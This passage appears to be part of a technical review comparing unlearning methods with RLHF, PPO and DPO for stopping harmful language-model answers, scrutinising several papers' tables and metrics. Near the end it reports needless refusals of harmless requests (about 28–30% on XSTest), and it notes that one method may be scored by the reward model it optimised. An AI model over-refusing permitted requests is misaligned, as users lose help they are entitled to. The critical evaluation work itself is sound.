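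Such a plot could also show whether the retaining term achieves anything that stopping the run early would not. In the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner. The same would be true of an unlearning method if a larger λ only produced earlier points on the same curve. In the TOFU experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a moderate retaining term improved forgetting, which suggests that the term can do more than early stopping.

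Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL than picking the best of n samples for a similar gain, and some changes raise KL without affecting quality. Comparing DPO and PPO by KL is fairer because both are designed to maximise reward while keeping KL as low as possible. Unlearning methods have no such common objective.

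For unlearning, the horizontal axis should therefore be KL on retained prompts, where any change is a departure from what the developer asked for, whichever method caused it. Unlearning is meant to change the model's outputs on forget-set prompts, so a low KL there is not desirable. Even on retained prompts, KL penalises harmless changes in style.

KL is also insensitive to rare leaks. If a model gives the forgotten answer 1% of the time, removing that answer while keeping the others in proportion changes the KL by only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. Two models could therefore be at almost the same point on the horizontal axis even though one never leaks and the other would probably leak within a hundred attempts. To show this difference, the vertical axis needs a score based on many sampled answers.

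## Unlearning and preference training in the same test

A developer who only wants a model to stop giving bad answers can use either unlearning or preference training, and researchers can score both methods on the same prompts. Several groups have done this, mostly with harmful requests, but their results conflict, partly because each group took more care with its own method than with the others.

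### An early claim to beat RLHF

In 2023, Yao and colleagues claimed that unlearning could align a model better than RLHF in 2% of the computing time. They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a Meta model from 2022. The forget set for unlearning contained harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. RLHF used both the harmful and the good answers from that dataset, in three stages of supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO.

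Each model then answered 200 forget-set prompts, 200 unseen harmful prompts and 200 ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. A classifier flagged harmful replies, and a reward model scored the answers to the TruthfulQA questions.

| | Harmful, forget-set prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Distinct tokens, unseen prompts | Reward on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 80% | −3.60 |
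| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34% | 38% | 81% | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 88% | −3.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 10% | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers | 6% | 7% | 82% | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 82% | −3.26 |

The random-answer version also trains the model to reply to harmful prompts with unrelated text. On unseen prompts, it gave harmful replies 7% of the time (14 replies), compared with 7.5% (15 replies) for RLHF. RLHF did better on the forget-set prompts, giving 8 harmful replies compared with 12 for the random-answer version.

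Plain gradient ascent had a larger lead on unseen prompts, with 6 harmful replies against 15. Two equally harmful models would differ by that much about 7% of the time. The replies from gradient ascent were also too repetitive to get a fluency score, which Yao and colleagues withhold when more than 80% of the text repeats a single character.

The ordinary questions may have favoured unlearning too. The retaining term used data from TruthfulQA, so the unlearned models had trained on the kind of question they were later tested on, while the RLHF models had trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yao and colleagues also chose the weights of the unlearning losses separately for each model but left RLHF's settings mostly at their defaults.

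They defend unreadable output by arguing that a developer with little money should stop harmful answers first. They say a user who gets one harmful answer among hundreds may lose trust at once, and that good answers cannot make up for it. This supports putting harmlessness before helpfulness, but it doesn't make blank space better than a refusal, since both are harmless.

The fixed-refusal version addresses this objection more directly. Yao and colleagues replaced the random text with "I can't assist it." and adjusted the loss weights again. The harmful rate stayed at 3%, and the replies were readable. They add that a developer could skip this training and replace any nonsense output with the sentence.

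That version is the best evidence for the paper's claim, although it no longer learns from negative examples alone. One stock sentence takes almost no effort to write, so the paper's argument about cost still holds. The headline claim is broader than the experiment supports. On one small model, unlearning reduced harmful answers about as much as a largely untuned RLHF run, and did it much faster.

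### Choosing which bad answers to unlearn

Feng and colleagues returned to the comparison in a 2026 ICML paper. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), estimates how much the model's preference score, J, would improve if it unlearned each bad answer, and gives more weight to the answers with the largest estimated gains.

For a bad answer x with unlearning weight ω, the estimated change is

ΔJ ≈ −(ω/2) · ∇J · ∇L_forget(x)

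where ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the model's weights change. Unlearning moves the weights against ∇L_forget(x). If that movement also raises J, the product of the two gradients is negative and the estimated change is positive.

U2A first unlearns the 1,000 to 2,000 answers with the largest expected gains. It then recalculates the gains, adds more answers and adjusts the weights, for up to ten rounds.

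This selection matters because a bad answer can contain a lot of acceptable text. Feng and colleagues scored each token in groups of bad answers from SafeRLHF. Unlearning a group mostly helped when over 60% of its tokens had below-average rewards, and mostly hurt when the share was lower.

But U2A needs some way to calculate J, and in RLHF a reward model does this. The paper uses Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B to score the final results and Beaver-7B-v3.0 to score individual tokens, but doesn't say which one guided the selection. If it was Skywork, the reported rewards partly measure how well U2A optimised the score it was tested on. Even if it was Beaver, U2A relied on a reward model trained on human comparisons, so it didn't learn from negative examples alone.

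### A test with a retrained reference

Feng and colleagues compared the two families of methods on SafeRLHF, for harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, for helpfulness. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, for UltraFeedback only, Qwen2.5-14B.

Their "original" models were released models that they had fine-tuned on a mixture of preferred and rejected answers. Rejected answers made up 65% of the mixture for SafeRLHF and 70% for UltraFeedback. The forget set held 4,069 of the rejected answers for SafeRLHF and 27,351 for UltraFeedback. This setup gave them a proper retrained reference, a model fine-tuned on the mixture without the forget set. They trained DPO and PPO on separate sets of 2,407 and 12,227 preference pairs.

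They chose these proportions for SafeRLHF after scoring 40 combinations on the alignment test set, so the test set was not fully independent. They say they took the baselines' settings from the original papers, whereas U2A's learning rate differed for each listed combination of model, dataset and unlearning method.

These are the paper's UltraFeedback results for Llama 3. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the distance from the retrained reference's reward.

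| | Reward | GPT-4 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5.00 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.7 |
| Retrained reference | −3.32 | 8.9% | 15.5% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole forget set | −4.76 | 7.1% | 13.1% | 1.4 |
| Gradient difference on the whole forget set | −2.30 | 9.8% | 17.9% | 1.0 |
| NPO on the whole forget set | −4.62 | 6.7% | 12.6% | 1.3 |
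| PPO | −1.30 | 19.4% | 23.4% | 2.0 |
| DPO | −0.28 | 19.1% | 25.3% | 3.0 |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | 1.11 | 21.3% | 24.8% | 4.4 |
| Gradient difference with U2A | 1.25 | 19.7% | 24.2% | 4.6 |
| NPO with U2A | −0.25 | 13.2% | 20.6% | 3.1 |

Unlearning the whole forget set scored far below DPO. Gradient ascent with U2A had a higher reward and GPT-4 win rate than DPO, but DPO's win rate was slightly higher after correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers. This suggests that U2A's answers were longer.

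The win rates have no error bars. Even if the judge scored responses to all 2,000 held-out prompts, a win rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The half-point length-controlled gap between DPO and gradient ascent with U2A would be indistinguishable from noise, and U2A's 2.3-point lead on the ordinary win rate would be weak evidence.

The paper also gives conflicting values for two results. DPO's length-controlled win rate with Llama 3 is 25.30% in the main comparison but 29.30% in an appendix, and the higher value would give DPO a clear lead instead of a near-tie. For Qwen, gradient ascent with U2A has a win rate of 14.97% in one table and 13.97% in another, and DPO's 14.46% lies between them.

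No single method wins across models either. With Llama 2, DPO had the higher reward, but gradient ascent with U2A had the higher length-controlled win rate, 20.1% compared with 16.6% for DPO. With Qwen, U2A had the higher reward and DPO had the higher ordinary win rate. The results show that selective unlearning can compete with preference training on UltraFeedback, but not that it is better.

### Harmful requests and the value of good answers

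Preference training did much better on SafeRLHF. The percentages here are ASR-Answer, one of four measures of how often a harmful request succeeds.

| | Llama 2: reward | Llama 2: harmful request succeeds | Llama 3: reward | Llama 3: harmful request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −20.4 | 83.7% | −19.8 | 84.8% |
| Retrained reference | −18.2 | 60.2% | −17.9 | 74.0% |
| PPO | −8.2 | 0% | −8.6 | 3.1% |
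| DPO | −8.1 | 0% | −7.2 | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with U2A | −16.0 | 11.2% | −7.6 | 16.2% |
| Gradient difference with U2A | −15.8 | 8.9% | −12.6 | 10.3% |
| NPO with U2A | −19.6 | 83.1% | −13.8 | 69.8% |

Feng and colleagues understate the gap with Llama 2 when they write that U2A showed no significant advantage. DPO raised the reward by 12.2 points, while the best U2A version raised it by 4.5. With Llama 3, gradient ascent with U2A nearly matched DPO's reward, but 16.2% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with none for DPO.

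A different measure searches the replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". After gradient ascent with U2A, 74.6% of Llama 2's replies contained no such phrases, but only 11.2% counted as successful by ASR-Answer. Many replies therefore seem to be neither refusals nor answers.

With Llama 3, the share of responses without a refusal phrase fell from 97.1% to 24.6%. Gradient ascent doesn't teach a model to refuse, so it probably brought back refusal behavior the model had learned earlier. Meta had trained the released Llama models to refuse harmful requests before Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad answers. Unlearning may look like a substitute for preference training here because it restored the effects of earlier preference training. Repeating the test on a model with no preference training would settle this.

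Feng and colleagues offer other explanations. They suspect that Llama 3 generalises better than Llama 2 and that the bad answers in SafeRLHF are noisier than those in UltraFeedback. They also argue that a model needs to learn what to say as well as what to avoid.

To test the last point, they added good answers to U2A's training on UltraFeedback. With Llama 3 and gradient ascent, the length-controlled win rate rose from 24.8% without good answers to 28.7%, 29.9% and 30.5% with proportions of 20%, 40% and 60%, respectively. At 40%, it exceeded both published figures for DPO. This supports their argument, but the more good answers U2A uses, the less it saves on collecting them.

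Gradient ascent with U2A took less computing time than PPO but more than DPO. One training epoch with Llama 2 on SafeRLHF took 172 minutes for PPO with its reward model, 27 for gradient ascent with U2A and 17 for DPO. With Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, the times were 1,136, 270 and 156 minutes, respectively.

Feng and colleagues adjust DPO's times upwards to match the number of samples U2A used, but they count a preference pair as one sample although it contains two answers. DPO's 2,407 pairs on SafeRLHF contain 4,814 answers, already more than the 4,069 listed for U2A. Yao and colleagues reported a large time saving over the full RLHF pipeline in 2023, but these figures give no reason to expect one over DPO.

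### When the retrained reference loses

With Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, the retrained reference had a reward of −3.32 and a length-controlled win rate of 15.5%. DPO, PPO and all three U2A versions scored higher on both. Feng and colleagues conclude that retraining is not the best unlearning strategy for preference alignment, because removing some bad answers helps more than removing others.

The reference's training data is another reason. The reference was not designed to give the best possible answers, and even after the forget set was removed, rejected answers made up about 32% of its fine-tuning examples on UltraFeedback and 39% on SafeRLHF.

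In the strict sense of unlearning, a method that has a higher reward than the reference has therefore overshot. An exactly unlearned Llama 3 would have a reward of about −3.32, with some variation between training runs. Gradient difference on the whole forget set came closest, at −2.30. Gradient difference with U2A had the best reward in the table but was furthest from the reference, at 4.6 points above it. A gap that large shows that the two models behave differently, although matching average rewards wouldn't prove that they behave alike.

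The same column of rewards thus gives two nearly opposite rankings, depending on whether the goal is a high reward or one that matches the reference's. A shared test can report both numbers, but averaging them into one score would both credit and penalise a method for moving away from the reference.

Feng and colleagues did include two measures meant for unlearning, membership inference and perplexity. They treat a higher AUC in the membership test as better unlearning, whereas PrivLeak would compare the AUC with the reference's. With Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, the AUC was 0.521 for the reference, 0.515 for plain gradient ascent and 0.556 for gradient ascent with U2A, so by PrivLeak's standard adding U2A made the match with the reference worse.

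None of these values is far from the 0.5 expected by chance, and the paper gives no value for the original model, so it isn't clear that the test could detect the forget set even before unlearning. U2A may also worsen perplexity. With Llama 3 on UltraFeedback, perplexity was 3.9 for the original model, 2.8 after plain gradient ascent and 9.4 after gradient ascent with U2A.

The paper doesn't report either measure for DPO or PPO. It compares the two families on preferences but not on forgetting, so it can't show whether DPO removes less of the unwanted material than unlearning does. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues trained their finished models further to see whether the bad answers came back.

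### Replacing the missing good answer

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, left out the preferred answers for a different reason. In the preference datasets they examined, preferred answers were often only slightly less harmful than rejected ones, and some were toxic, yet DPO trains a model to imitate the preferred answers.

Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), keeps the answers that people rejected and lets the model write the alternatives. With ρ again standing for an answer's probability relative to the starting model, the loss is

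L_D²O = −average of log σ( β · average of log ρ(own answers) − α · log ρ(rejected) )

In the experiments, the inner average covers 11 of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and α and β are both 0.1. DPO uses a single preferred answer in place of this average. Averaging over several answers reduces the damage from any one harmful answer.

Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. One reward model scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and another scored helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with Alpaca's.

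| | Answers to move towards | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | (starting model) | 1.36 | −11.86 | (not applicable) |
| Gradient ascent | None | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| D²O without its own answers | None | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO | Human-preferred | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO on D²O's data | The model's own | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | The model's own | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

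The model trained with gradient ascent did worst of all the trained models on harmfulness, the reverse of the method's result in Yao and colleagues' test on the same dataset. The training seems to have hardly changed the model, though Duan and colleagues call the result catastrophic unlearning. Harmfulness and helpfulness barely moved, and the MMLU score went from 38.61 to 38.63. The low win rate doesn't contradict this, because it leaves out ties. Another model in the study won only 21.8% of its comparisons with Alpaca, yet GPT-4 rated 80.2% of its replies as equal or better.

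The most informative rows to compare are DPO and D²O without its own answers. Removing those answers gives D²O the same loss as NPO, apart from a constant factor. *CALIBURN* (2026) also describes NPO's loss as preference optimisation without the preferred answer. Leaving out the human-preferred answers made almost no difference here. Harmfulness was −0.91 without them and −1.02 with them, and the win rate was slightly higher without them.

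In the later SafeRLHF test by Feng and colleagues, NPO was far behind DPO even when combined with U2A. The two studies started from different models, and a model that had just been fine-tuned on harmful answers may need more guidance than Alpaca did. Learning rates could also explain some of the gap. Whether NPO appears as good as DPO or much worse can therefore depend on the set-up, even when the preference data are closely related.

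D²O's lead over DPO comes from both its training data and its loss. Training ordinary DPO on the model's own answers instead of the human-preferred ones lowered harmfulness from −1.02 to −2.97. Switching to D²O's loss on the same data lowered it further, to −4.27.

The quality of those answers was crucial. Duan and colleagues gave the model various instructions, including moral ones, when generating them. Without these instructions, D²O's harmfulness score was 1.09, hardly better than Alpaca's. "Negative samples only" therefore describes only the human labels, since the model also learns from examples of better behaviour that it wrote itself.

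Two people also rated replies to 200 prompts without knowing which model produced them. They judged D²O's replies less harmful than those from Alpaca and from a DPO model trained on the full dataset, and about as helpful as the DPO model's. This makes it less likely that D²O's results came merely from exploiting the automatic scorer.

In another test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, Duan and colleagues added good answers filtered by GPT-4o. Harmfulness changed only from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. The good answers affected helpfulness more than harmfulness, which fits the improvement Feng and colleagues found on UltraFeedback.

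### Shared goals for both families

*Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) proposes three goals that a tester could also apply to preference training. It defines the forget set as any outputs the developer doesn't want, whether or not the training data contained them. *Accuracy* is the share of unwanted outputs in the training data that the model no longer produces. *Generalizability* is the share of unwanted outputs outside the training data that the model no longer produces. *Locality* is the share of retained prompts on which the model gives the same output as before.

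The first two work equally well for an unlearned model and a DPO model. Under the strict definition, an output counts as forgotten only if no prompt can produce it. No finite test can confirm this, but testers can estimate both shares from samples.

Locality is harder to measure the same way for both methods. If DPO turns a vague answer to an ordinary question into a clear one, the locality score falls because the output changed, even though that change was the purpose of the training. Preference training needs a measure of whether retained answers are at least as good as before. In unlearning, a person who asked for the removal of her data may want everything else to stay the same.

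The broad definition also means that a retrained model isn't always a useful target. If a forget set consists entirely of outputs that were never in the training data, as with the harmful answers Yao and colleagues collected, a reference model retrained without them would be no different from the original. Closeness to that reference wouldn't be a meaningful measure of unlearning, though preference measures or a count of unwanted outputs would still make sense.

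*DualOptim+* (2026) adds a measure that the earlier comparisons lack. It treats safety alignment as a special case of unlearning, with 2,000 safety instructions as the forget set and 20,000 ordinary instructions as the retain set. A classifier judges whether replies to harmful requests are safe, and a test called XSTest counts needless refusals.

The method in *DualOptim+* changes how the optimiser combines updates for the two sets. Of the methods compared, it had the best trade-off between safety and retained ability, but it still refused 28.1% of the harmless requests, compared with 29.2% and 30.3% for two alternatives.
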